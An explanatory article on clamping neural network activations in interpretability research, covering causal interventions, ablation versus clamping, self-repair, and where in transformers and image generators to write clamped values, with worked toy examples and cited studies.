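# Clamping neural network activations to chosen and extreme values in interpretability research

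## What clamping an activation means

Clamping is an experimental technique in interpretability research, the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A researcher overwrites one internal quantity of a network with a fixed number, lets the rest of the network compute as usual, and compares the output with that of an untouched run. The number may be one the network often produces by itself, or one many times larger than any it produces. Researchers intervene because observing a network reveals only what occurs together. A quantity that rises whenever a text concerns bridges may drive the network's output about bridges or only accompany it. Forcing the quantity to a new value helps to tell these cases apart.

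### A small network

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps that use constants, called weights, adjusted during training. Its basic part is the neuron, which Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, describe as the smallest entity in a network that can represent a concept. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, commonly ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron's activation is its output for a given input.

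Suppose a very small network receives the pair of numbers (3, 1) as input. Neuron A subtracts the second number from the first, so its activation is ReLU(3 − 1) = 2. Neuron B subtracts the first from the second, so its activation is ReLU(1 − 3) = 0. Neurons that process the same numbers in parallel form a layer, and a large network stacks dozens of layers.

In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer reads from a shared vector called the residual stream and adds its result to it. The stream of the small network starts as (3, 1). Neuron A adds its activation, 2, times the vector (−1, 3), while neuron B has an activation of zero and adds nothing. The stream becomes (3, 1) + 2 × (−1, 3) = (1, 7). Real transformers also contain attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) write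 the full update as z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l), where z is the stream, l is the layer number, a is the contribution from attention and m is the contribution from the neurons.

A normalisation layer rescales the stream to a standard size before passing it to another layer. In the model McGrath and colleagues studied, it divides the vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each component by a learned weight. The root mean square of (1, 7) is √((1 + 49)/2) = 5, so the rescaled vector is (0.2, 1.4). The small network normalises only once, before the output, and without learned weights, whereas transformers usually normalise before every layer.

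The last step turns the rescaled vector into logits, one score for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In the small network, the only two candidates are "road" and "bridge", and their logits are the two rescaled numbers, 0.2 and 1.4. A standard formula converts logits into probabilities. With two candidates, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, and a difference of 1.2 gives "bridge" a probability of about 77 per cent.

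Single neurons are often awkward objects of study. In a small language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text alike. They therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of more specific parts:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

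Each dᵢ is a feature direction, fᵢ(x) is that feature's activation on the input, and b is a constant vector. Training rewards close reconstruction and penalises large activations, so most activations are zero on any one input. For example, a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.14, 0.99) could describe the stream (1, 7) with the last feature alone, at an activation of about 7.07. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on the residual stream of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token.

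Here, "unit" means whatever the researcher clamps, which can be a neuron, an SAE feature, or a channel of an image network. A channel is the grid of activations that one filter computes across the image.

### Clamping as a do-operation

The formal account of such experiments comes from the study of causality. In *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, first presented in 1994, Pearl (2013) contrasts observing a certain barometer reading with setting the barometer to that reading. Only the observation is informative about an approaching storm. Pearl writes the observation as X = x and the action as do(X = x). Ordinarily some mechanism determines X from its causes. The do-operation replaces that mechanism with the constant x and leaves every other mechanism as it was, so the action can change only what is causally downstream of X.

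McGrath and colleagues apply this to neural networks by treating the network's computation as the causal model. The input text supplies the outside conditions, and the activations are the variables. Clamping a unit with activation a to a value c is then do(a = c), so the unit returns c whatever its inputs are, and all later steps run as before. They also point out that a researcher studying a network knows the causal model completely, can read every variable and can repeat interventions at will, whereas an epidemiologist or economist usually can do none of this. The difficulty is that a network has an enormous number of variables, and few of them have an obvious meaning.

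Clamping neuron A with do(a = 10) changes the small network's stream to (3, 1) + 10 × (−1, 3) = (−7, 31). Dividing the stream by its root mean square, about 22.5, gives logits of −0.31 and 1.38. The clamp therefore raises the logit difference from 1.20 to 1.69, an effect of 0.49. Neuron B stays at zero because A has no connection to B.

A clamp can also reverse a network's answer. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) includes an example of a tiny network whose answer is "true" when its output is above zero. On one input, its first hidden neuron has an activation of −0.34 and the output is −1.2, so the answer is false. Clamping the neuron to 1.34 on the same input raises the output to 0.48, which changes the answer to true.

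Because an SAE is a separate network from the model, a researcher who clamps one of its features must also write the change back into x, the vector that the model uses. If the researcher keeps the part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct, clamping feature i to c means replacing x with x + (c − fᵢ(x))dᵢ.

### Five interventions on one unit

Clamping is one of several ways to alter a network's activations. Ablation removes a unit's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Steering adds a multiple of some direction to the network's internal state. Scaling multiplies a unit's activation by a factor. Patching replaces an activation with the one recorded when the network ran on another input.

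The table shows these operations applied to neuron A on the input where its natural activation is 2 and on another input where it is 0. In this example, the average activation is 1 and the recorded value is 3. The logit difference is for the first input.

| Intervention | Rule | Natural activation 2 | Natural activation 0 | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | a | 2 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Clamping | a = 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.69 |
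| Ablation to zero | a = 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.89 |
| Ablation to the mean | a = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Steering | h + 3v | 5 | 3 | 1.58 |
| Scaling | 5a | 10 | 0 | 1.69 |
| Patching | a = a(x′) | 3 | 3 | 1.41 |

In the steering row, v is (−1, 3), the vector that A adds to the stream. The neuron's activation stays at 2, but the later steps receive the same input as if it were 5. In general, v does not have to belong to a single unit.

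Clamping to 10 and scaling by 5 both give 10 on the first input, but on the second, where the activation is 0, clamping gives 10 and scaling gives 0. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "hard" intervention for one that replaces a mechanism with a constant, and "interventional" for one that can build the new mechanism out of the old one. Clamping and ablation are hard interventions, and so is patching once the researcher has chosen the other input. Steering and scaling keep the old mechanism running, so the final value still varies with the input. If a researcher intervenes twice on the same unit, a second clamp replaces the first, while a second round of steering adds to the first and takes the value from 5 to 8.

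Formally, ablation is clamping to a particular constant. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), for example, describes removing a unit's influence by clamping it to a fixed value. It reports that clamping a unit to its average hurt the network's performance more than clamping it to zero, which suggests that the effect of "removal" depends on the constant. The separate name is still useful because researchers ablate a unit to learn what the network loses without it, whereas they clamp it to a high value to learn what it can cause.

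Researchers also use these terms loosely in other ways. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, cite some experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15 as activation patching, though by the rules above they are scaling. Programmers use "clamp" to mean keeping a number within limits. Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, use it in this sense for a method that raises an activation to a minimum if it is below that minimum and otherwise leaves it alone. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, also clamp neurons to a range. Here clamping always means overwriting an activation with one fixed value.

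Clamping predates the language models that researchers now mostly apply it to. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) describes fixing a sentiment unit in a recurrent network, which processes text one step at a time, and *GAN Dissection* (2018) describes forcing units on and off in an image generator. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Bau, Belinkov and colleagues modified neurons to control tense, number and gender in translations. Researchers later experimented on individual neurons in transformers, and Lee and colleagues survey some of these experiments. Work on SAE features followed, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature of Templeton and colleagues.

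### The natural range

Whether a clamped value counts as extreme depends on the unit's natural range, which is the span of values it takes on a stated set of ordinary inputs. If neuron A stays between 0 and 4 over a thousand sampled inputs, a clamp at 3 is within its range and a clamp at 10 is out of range. Researchers often trim the ends of the span so that a few outliers do not set the limits. Liu and Chen, for example, use the 0.1th to the 99.9th percentile. The same idea applies to whole vectors. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares the lengths of activation vectors across 3,000 trials and finds that the ratio between two of them normally lies between 0.90 and 1.11 (the 5th to 95th percentile). Its interventions changed the length by a factor of 0.91 to 1.10, which is within that range.

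The range is defined on a stated set because a different sample can give a different range. Liu and Chen's prompts are short templates about grammatical agreement and pronouns, so their ranges describe the neurons on sentences of that kind and may not hold for legal prose or computer code. Even a very large sample has this limitation. Lu and colleagues used 912,000 samples of model behaviour to set their minimum at the 25th percentile of activity along a direction associated with the model's default assistant character. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) later found that thresholds set on English text do not transfer to other languages. A value that is abnormally low for English may be normal for the model in another language.

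The problem is most severe for rare features. In Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, about 65 per cent of the features were never active over a sample of ten million tokens. On that sample, the natural range of such a feature is only zero, so any positive clamp is out of range. A larger or more specialised sample might include inputs that activate some of these features.

Clamping a unit to a value within its usual range can still create an unrealistic internal state, because a combination of values can be out of range even when each value is ordinary. Neurons A and B compute opposite differences, so no input can make both positive. If an input puts B at 2 and A at 0, clamping A to 2 gives it a common value but produces the pair (2, 2), which the network never reaches by itself.

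### What a unit can cause and what it normally causes

Researchers use clamping to support the claim that a unit *can* cause an effect, meaning that setting it to the value c changes the output in a certain way. They also use it to support a different claim, that the unit *normally* causes the effect. This means that the unit belongs to the natural mechanism, the computation that produces the behaviour on ordinary inputs without intervention. A successful clamp, properly compared with an untouched run, establishes the first claim for the inputs and values tested. The second claim also requires that the unit reach comparable values on ordinary inputs where the behaviour occurs, and that later layers respond to the clamp through the same computation they use on those inputs.

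Suppose the example also has a later neuron C, which becomes active only when the second number in the stream exceeds 20 and then raises the logit for "bridge". Suppose also that ordinary inputs never take that number above 15. Clamping A to 10 takes it to 31, so C becomes active and part of the rise in the logit now comes through C. The experiment correctly shows that A can promote "bridge", but it is partly wrong as an account of how the network ordinarily arrives at "bridge", because C plays no role on ordinary inputs. A hidden pathway is a route like this one, which an intervention can activate but ordinary inputs never do.

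Grant and colleagues observe that causal interventions in general assume that the states they create are realistic for the network, and that researchers often don't test this assumption. Liu and Chen call an intervention successful if it produces the intended answer, but they count the success as misleading about the natural mechanism if the answer depends on later computation that does not occur in natural runs with the same output. Geiger and colleagues say that knowing which components carry a variable makes it possible to control the network through them, but being able to control a network does not reveal how it reasons. Showing that an intervention can cause a behaviour may be enough for someone who only wants to change it, but explaining the behaviour requires showing that the model produces it the same way without the intervention.

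## What setting a unit on can show that switching it off cannot

Ablating a unit tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour, meaning that the behaviour weakens or disappears without it. Clamping the unit to a high value tests whether it is sufficient, meaning that giving it a certain value produces the behaviour. Neither property implies the other. If each of two units can produce a behaviour alone, both are sufficient and neither is necessary. If the behaviour requires both at once, both are necessary and neither is sufficient.

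Ablation cannot show what a silent unit would do if it were active, as the small network with neurons A and B illustrates. On the input (2, 2), both neurons compute a difference of zero, so both are silent. The stream stays at (2, 2), the two logits are equal, and "bridge" has a probability of 50 per cent. Ablating either neuron replaces a zero with a zero and changes nothing. Clamping A to 2 moves the stream to (0, 8) and raises the probability of "bridge" to about 80 per cent. If B adds its activation times the vector (3, −1), clamping B to 2 moves the stream to (8, 0) and lowers the probability to about 20 per cent. Clamping therefore shows that the neurons push in opposite directions, while ablating them on this input gives the same result as ablating neurons that do nothing. Most SAE features are silent on any one input, so ablating them usually has this limitation.

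### When the network compensates for an ablation

Ablation can also mislead when the unit is active, because other parts of the network may make up for the loss. McGrath and colleagues found this by comparing two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output contributes to a logit when every other layer keeps its original output. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the layer is ablated and all later layers can react. On 1,209 factual prompts, in a language model with 7 billion parameters, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer might also disrupt the later ones.

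Later layers partly compensated for the ablation. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 by replacing its output with outputs recorded on other prompts, attention layer 20 contributed more to the correct answer than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late neuron layers, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle of the network, the two reactions together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. A layer that directly contributes 10 logits would then appear, under ablation, to contribute about 3.

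McGrath and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy model, y = x + f(x, u), where u is the input, x normally equals u, and f is a backup that returns 0 while x equals u and returns u otherwise. If u is 5, the output is normally 5 + 0 = 5. Ablating x gives 0 + 5 = 5, so the total effect is zero even though x normally supplies the entire output. The backup also distorts the effect of clamping. Setting x to 8 gives 8 + 5 = 13, so the output rises by 8 although x rose by only 3.

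Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work from whole layers to single attention heads and from factual prompts to training text in general. They found self-repair here too, but it was incomplete and noisy, and its size differed between heads. Researchers therefore cannot correct an ablation result by multiplying it by a standard factor.

The explanation of self-repair is in dispute. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the later units do not react to damage at all. On their account these units oppose the ablated unit all the time, and ablation merely releases the opposition. They had four language models judge statements true or false, with each true statement paired with a false version. In each model they identified one or two "core" neurons that carried slightly more than half of the effect on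 the verdict. They then clamped the core to a series of values and measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict. Within the natural range, the contribution followed an approximately straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The dose λ is 1 at the core's natural value, −1 at its value on the paired statement, and 0 halfway between. The constant "own" is what the later unit contributes at the midpoint, and γ is the slope. A unit that switched on only after damage would give a flat line followed by a rise. The researchers picked 81 later units whose output weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsehood. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at the doses in between fairly well. This is good evidence for a standing opposition in true-or-false judgements, the main task they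 studied, and they found the same pattern in seven attention heads of the small model GPT-2. It is still unclear whether this opposition accounts for self-repair in general.

Their scale also shows that setting a unit to zero may not remove its information. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The midpoint is 3, so on the true statement λ equals the clamped value minus 3. Ablation to zero is then a dose of −3, three times as far from the midpoint as the false statement's own value. A researcher who meant to delete the neuron's information about truth has instead given the later layers an exaggerated version of "false".

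### The sentiment neuron

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, by Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, gives an early example of what clamping adds to a correlation. The researchers trained a recurrent network of 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte of text (roughly, the next character). The training used no labels for which reviews were favourable. When they later used the network's activations to classify film reviews as positive or negative, they found that a single unit held nearly all the relevant information. A threshold on that unit classified 92.30 per cent of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for all 4,096 units together.

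The accuracy shows that the unit tracks sentiment, but not that the network uses it when writing. To test whether it does, the researchers held the unit at +1 or −1 on every step while the network generated reviews. The network produced sentences such as "Best hammock ever!" at +1 and "A waste of time and money." at −1. Overwriting one number was enough to set the general tone, and trying both values showed which sign produces which tone. Ablation would have been much less informative. When a unit's sign carries the meaning, setting it to zero is closer to giving it a neutral reading than to removing it, and the network would still have written reviews of one tone or another.

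The evidence consists of printed samples, with no count of how often the clamp succeeded. All the negative samples contained negative sentences, but some also contained positive ones, such as "Great little item." The researchers suggest this may be because the training data include more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. If so, the clamp was working against the rest of the network's tendency towards praise.

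Pushing a unit in both directions is equally useful in newer models. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) does this with an SAE feature for coffee. On the prompt "My favorite drink is", a coefficient of +2 brought coffee into the continuation, and −2 suppressed it. The paper calls this clamping, but a coefficient of 0 leaves the model unchanged, so the method is a form of steering.

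### Doors on buildings but not in the sky

*GAN Dissection* reports the fullest early comparison of switching units off and on. David Bau, Jun-Yan Zhu and colleagues studied image generators from generative adversarial networks (GANs). A generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture through a series of layers, and these had learned to produce scenes such as churches, bedrooms and conference rooms. The researchers intervened mostly on the fourth layer, which has 512 channels.

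They first measured how closely each channel's activity correlated with objects in the image. For each channel, they marked the parts of the image where its activation exceeded a threshold, and compared them with the regions that a separate image-labelling model identified as, for example, trees. The score was the area of overlap divided by the total area the two covered. A channel with a high score for trees is active where trees appear, but it may not cause them to appear.

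For the causal test, they split the layer's activations into those of a chosen set of units U, at chosen positions, and all the rest. If f stands for the remaining layers, the two altered images are:

- with the units off, x_off = f(0, rest)
- with the units on, x_on = f(k, rest)

The constant k differs for each class of object. For doors, k sets each unit to its average activation at the places where doors appear in ordinary images. Each clamped value is therefore typical of a door, but the generator may never produce those values in those surroundings.

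The average causal effect of the units U on an object class c is:

δ(U → c) = E[s_c(x_on)] − E[s_c(x_off)]

Here s_c is 1 where the labelling model finds the object and 0 elsewhere, and E is the average over images and positions. The researchers divided the difference by the share of the image that the object normally covers, so that rare and common objects can be compared. If trees normally cover 20 per cent of the image, 30 per cent with the units on and 5 per cent with them off, the effect is (30 − 5)/20 = 1.25. Of the 25-point difference, 10 points come from switching the units on (sufficiency) and 15 from switching them off (necessity), so the effect doesn't measure either one alone.

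Objects tended to depend on several units at once, but 512 units contain far too many sets of 20 to try them all. The researchers gave every unit an adjustable degree of intervention between 0 and 1. They optimised these degrees for a large causal effect, with a penalty that favoured small sets, and kept the 20 units with the highest values.

Switching off a set of 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows from images of conference rooms, depending on which set was chosen. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms but hard to remove from bedrooms. The researchers suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that the scene must have one. The ablations alone cannot distinguish this hypothesis from the possibility that units outside the set of 20 also produce chairs.

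Switching units on showed how their effect depended on the surrounding image. The researchers set the 20 door units to k at a single position in the layer, and repeated this at many positions in images of churches. Doors appeared on buildings, especially where there was already a window or brickwork. Each new door suited its building in size, orientation, material and style, even though the clamped values were the same every time. The clamp could also enlarge an existing door. No door appeared in the sky or on trees.

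The researchers describe this as a veto by later layers. They traced the change caused by the clamp through the network and found that it grew from layer to layer until the twelfth. By the fourteenth, it was larger near buildings than near trees and sky. The paper does not explain how the later layers suppress the door.

Clamping the door units on at layer four is sufficient to produce a door only in a suitable place, because the later layers combine those units with everything around them. Someone who tried the clamp only in the sky would wrongly conclude that the units have nothing to do with doors. The failures there also indicate that the later layers compute something about where doors belong. Ablation is poorly suited to finding this, since the door units contribute little in an empty sky and switching them off there would leave the picture much the same.

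### Effects that change sign

The effect of a clamp can depend on the state of other units as well as the input. A component's effect may even reverse direction depending on whether a second component is free to respond or held fixed. Huang and Liu (2026) report an example in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, in which they asked the language model Qwen3-4B to pick a whole number from 1 to 30.

On one prompt the model answered 17. When the researchers raised one neuron's activation just before the answer, the model answered 15 instead. Both answers begin with 1, so the researchers measured the effect on the second digit, using the log-odds of 7 against 5. An increase of one nat, the unit of log-odds, multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The edit lowered the log-odds from +0.390 to −0.030 nat, just low enough to make 5 more likely than 7.

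They then partly reversed the edit, either by replacing the output of one attention head in layer 33 or by replacing the outputs of that layer's other 31 heads. The two replacements had almost the same effect on the choice between 7 and 5 when measured at the point of replacement. By the end of the network, replacing the single head had moved the log-odds by 0.153 nat, while replacing the other heads had moved them by only 0.034. The difference arose in the neurons of the last two layers, 34 and 35. Clamping those neurons' outputs to their values from the edited run reduced the gap from 0.119 to 0.0025 nat.

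The change of sign appeared on a second prompt, when the researchers replaced the 31 heads. When the neurons of layer 35 were free to respond, letting those of layer 34 respond as well added 0.0106 nat to the effect. When layer 35 was held fixed, letting layer 34 respond subtracted 0.0118 nat. So even for one prompt and one replacement, whether layer 34 promotes or suppresses 7 depends on whether layer 35 can respond.

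These quantities are tiny. A change of 0.01 nat alters the odds by about 1 per cent, and on this prompt 7 led 5 by more than 10 nats, so the answer was 17 throughout. The researchers also calculated the figures from saved activations instead of rerunning the model for each condition. The result proves that a sign change can occur but does not show how often one matters.

Ahmad and colleagues found a much larger reversal in the related model Qwen2.5-7B. One late neuron opposed the correct verdict by 5.7 nats when the core neurons had their natural values. As the researchers changed the core, the neuron's contribution rose through zero and reached 8.7 nats in favour of the original verdict. They pushed the core well past its value on the opposite statement, so part of this reversal may depend on out-of-range values. Even so, it would be unsafe to label such a neuron "for" or "against" the verdict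 without stating the core neurons' values.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer a general account of why the same push works in one context and fails in another. They measure a concept by the total probability of the tokens that express it. A small change v to the network's internal state then changes this probability by approximately:

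σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv)

For a clamped SAE feature, v is the vector that the clamp adds to the internal state. J describes how strongly each logit responds to small changes at that point in the network, so Jv lists the resulting logit changes. The list r has a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other. Each token is weighted by its current probability in both the standard deviations σ and the correlation.

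The first factor, capacity, is large when the change has a strong effect of any kind on the output. In the four language models that Shafran and Geva tested, capacity was concentrated in the equivalent of about 23 to 47 directions, roughly 1 per cent of the residual stream's dimensions, and these directions varied with the context. A vector that lies mostly outside them has little effect on the output, however well it tracks the concept.

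Responsiveness, the second factor, depends on how probable the concept already is. In the small network, which has only two tokens, raising the logit difference by 0.1 changes the probability p of "bridge" by about 0.1 × p(1 − p). This is 1.8 percentage points when p is 77 per cent, but only 0.1 points when p is 1 or 99 per cent. Consistent with this, interventions that kept the text reasonably fluent mostly raised the probability of tokens that were already plausible. About 94.5 per cent of the added probability went to the top 2.5 per cent of tokens.

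Alignment, the third factor, is high when the logit changes favour the concept's tokens over others. When it is negative, the push suppresses the concept it is supposed to promote. Shafran and Geva calculated the most effective direction for the same concept in different contexts and found the directions had little in common. A direction taken from one context kept at most about 40 per cent of its alignment in another.

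The effect of a push depends on both the output's sensitivity and the push's alignment, as an example with the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" shows. Researchers pushed the model towards green at different words and estimated the effect on the next token. The output was over three times as sensitive to changes at the last word as at earlier ones. But alignment was only 0.14 at the last word, compared with 0.88 at "green", and the estimated effect of the push was 3.2 times as large at "green" as at the last word.

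They tested the account more widely, on 50 concepts and 16,000 passages of web text, comparing cases in the top and bottom quarters for each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect of an intervention by 84 per cent, low responsiveness reduced it by 95 per cent, and low alignment could reverse it. A failed clamp therefore has at least three possible explanations, and only some of them concern the unit itself. If the concept was implausible in that sentence, another prompt may give a different result. The formula is an approximation for small changes, so it can be inaccurate for a very large clamp.

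### Matching the question to the intervention

In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) measure sufficiency and necessity on a common scale. They paired questions about things a language model knows, such as a famous film, with questions about things it does not. The model declines to answer the second kind more often, and the difference between the two rates is the natural contrast. Installation copies a feature's value from the unknown case into the known one, and is scored by the fraction of the contrast that appears. Removal copies the value in the other direction, and is scored by the fraction that disappears. Both are forms of patching, so the value always comes from an ordinary input.

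In Llama 3.1 8B, a direction that separates known from unknown things scored 0.89 for installation and 0.07 for removal. Installing the value raised the rate of declining to answer by about 40 percentage points, out of a natural contrast of about 45, while removing it lowered the rate by about 3. A similar direction in Gemma 2 2B scored 0.27 for installation and 0.61 for removal. A researcher who only removed the direction would have dismissed it in Llama, and one who only installed it would have underrated it in Gemma. The two scores can also agree. In a much smaller model, a set of 147 features for subject–verb agreement scored about 0.95 on both tests.

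Che and Li note that compensation by later components may have lowered the removal score in Llama. The effect of removal also depends on where it is done. In a separate experiment on refusals, removing a direction's contribution at one layer and one word reduced refusals by 6 percentage points, while removing it at every layer and word reduced them by 45. Che and Li therefore add a "rescue" test, in which they disturb the network early, restore the feature's natural value later, and measure how much of the behaviour returns. Rescue can reveal a contribution that removal misses because several components carry the same information.

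The table adapts their scheme to the wider set of questions that ablation and clamping can address. Each conclusion holds for the inputs, positions and values that the researcher tested.

| Question | Intervention | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Does the unit track the concept? | None; record its activation on many inputs | The two occur together, with no claim about cause |
| Is the unit necessary? | Ablate it on inputs where it is active and the behaviour occurs | If the behaviour weakens, it depends on the unit; if not, the unit may be unimportant or other parts may compensate |
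| Is the unit sufficient? | Clamp it high on inputs where it is silent and the behaviour is absent | If the behaviour appears, the unit can cause it in that context |
| In which direction does it push? | Clamp it to a high and a low value, or to both signs | The sign of its effect in that context |
| Where does the effect occur? | Repeat the same clamp across many inputs and positions | The contexts in which the rest of the network lets the effect through |
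| Does the effect depend on another unit? | Repeat the clamp with the other unit free and then held fixed | Whether the second unit strengthens, weakens or reverses the effect |
| Do the unit's ordinary values carry the behaviour? | Patch in its value from a matched input where the behaviour occurs | The share of the natural difference that this value can reproduce |
| Does an earlier change act through the unit? | Keep the earlier change and restore the unit's natural value | The share of the change's effect that the restored value reverses |

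## Choosing where in the network to write the value

An instruction such as "clamp the dog neuron to 145" does not fully specify where to write the value. A neuron computes its output in steps, and a researcher can overwrite the result of any step. The network also repeats this computation at every token, so the researcher must choose which tokens to apply the clamp to. Two experiments can therefore clamp the same neuron to the same value but affect the network differently.

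### Before or after the activation function

A simple neuron computes a weighted sum, called its pre-activation z, and applies ReLU to get its activation a. Setting z to 10 has the same result as setting a to 10, but negative values have different effects at the two sites. Setting z to −10 switches the neuron off, because ReLU turns negative inputs into zero. Setting a to −10 makes the neuron subtract ten times its output vector from the residual stream, which a ReLU neuron never does without intervention.

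Many current language models replace ReLU with a smoother function, SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). It is close to z for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones, with a minimum of about −0.28 in between. Clamping the pre-activation therefore cannot push the activation below about −0.28, but clamping the activation itself can set it to any value.

Models use the dip despite its small size, so even a small activation can matter if it has the wrong sign. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025), reversing the sign of the negative activations in a selected 2 per cent of a model's neurons raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 6.50 to 2,277. Reversing the signs did more harm than setting the same values to zero.

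The advantage of writing the value after the function is that the researcher knows what the neuron will add to the stream. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) present a tool, *LM-Debugger*, that does this for GPT-2, whose neurons have the simple form above. They express a layer's output as m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where mᵢ is a neuron's activation and vᵢ is its output vector. A user can switch a neuron off by setting mᵢ to zero, or on by setting it to the largest activation in the layer.

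Given the words "My wife is working as a", GPT-2 ranked "nurse", "teacher" and "waitress" highest. Geva and colleagues searched for neurons whose output vectors raise the scores of software-related words, and switched on two of them. The top predictions became "software", "programmer", "consultant" and "developer". Geva and colleagues could predict the direction of the change because they had selected the neurons by what those neurons add to the residual stream.

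### Gated layers

Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use gated layers, in which each neuron reads the stream twice. One set of weights produces a gate value g, and another, called the up-projection, produces a value u. The neuron then adds

SiLU(g) · u · w

to the stream, where w is its vector of output weights. (Gemma uses a function similar to SiLU.) As Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out, u can be positive or negative, so the same neuron adds w to the stream on some inputs and subtracts it on others.

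A researcher can write a value in three places: the gate output SiLU(g), the up-projection u, or their product. Researchers disagree about which to treat as the neuron's activation. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) defines it as the product. In *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026) instead intervened on the gate output, setting it to zero or multiplying it by a factor.

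The site makes no difference for those two operations, because setting any of the three quantities to zero removes the neuron's contribution and tripling any of them triples it. But a clamp to a fixed value has different effects at each site, as the table shows for two invented inputs. Each figure is the effective dose, which is the number that finally multiplies w.

| Clamp | Input with g = 2, u = 3 | Input with g = −1, u = −3 |
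|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| Gate output at 10 | 30 | −30 |
| Up-projection at 145 | 255 | −39 |
| Product at 145 | 145 | 145 |

Clamping u at 145 leaves the gate free to vary, so the effective dose is 145 × SiLU(g). It is 255 when g is 2, zero when g is 0, and −39 when g is −1. The clamp only scales the gate's output by a large constant, so the neuron's contribution still depends on the input and can even reverse direction. Fixing the dose requires clamping the product of u and SiLU(g).

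The number 145 also has no absolute meaning. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves that multiplying a neuron's up-projection weights by a constant and dividing its output weights by the same constant leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. With a constant of 10, a natural u of 3 becomes 30, and a clamp at 145 has the effect that a clamp at 14.5 had before. Gerstner and Schütze note that flipping the signs of both sets of weights also preserves the neuron's behaviour, so the constant can be −1. A clamped value of u is therefore informative only in comparison with the values that the same neuron takes naturally.

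### The layer

A neuron belongs to one layer, so choosing the neuron also determines where to write the value. With SAE features, the researcher must choose the place first, because each SAE describes the activations at one place in the network.

A clamp can affect only the computation after it. Clamping an early layer leaves many later layers that can fit the change to its context, as the image generator did with its doors, but those layers also have more opportunity to compensate for it. An early layer may also be unsuitable because the network has not yet computed the concept being studied. A change made in a late layer reaches the logits almost directly.

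In practice, convenience has strongly influenced where researchers write the value. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, partly because they expected to find abstract features there. The residual stream is also smaller than a layer of neurons, so training an SAE on it takes less compute. It sums the outputs of all earlier layers, so it can bring together a feature that the model computes in pieces across several layers.

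O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, picked the sixth layer of the small model Phi-3 Mini because their SAE had a much lower training loss there than elsewhere. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, developed their method on layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B because they expected the second half of the model to respond well. They then tested whether the method carried over to layer 17, which they chose arbitrarily. None of these choices came from comparing the effects of clamping across all the layers. A low training loss means that the SAE describes a layer's activations well, but the layer may still be a poor place to change behaviour.

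*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares interventions at two layers in each of two Gemma models. Another model rated the replies from 0 to 2 for how well they combined the intended concept with fluency and relevance. Steering with SAE features scored 0.177 at layer 10 and 0.151 at layer 20 of the smaller model, and 0.191 at layer 20 and 0.140 at layer 31 of the larger one. Scores for clamping the features barely differed between layers. Two other steering methods, which learn their directions from labelled examples, also did better at the earlier layer in both models. However, each layer had its own list of 500 concepts, so some of the difference may come from the concepts.

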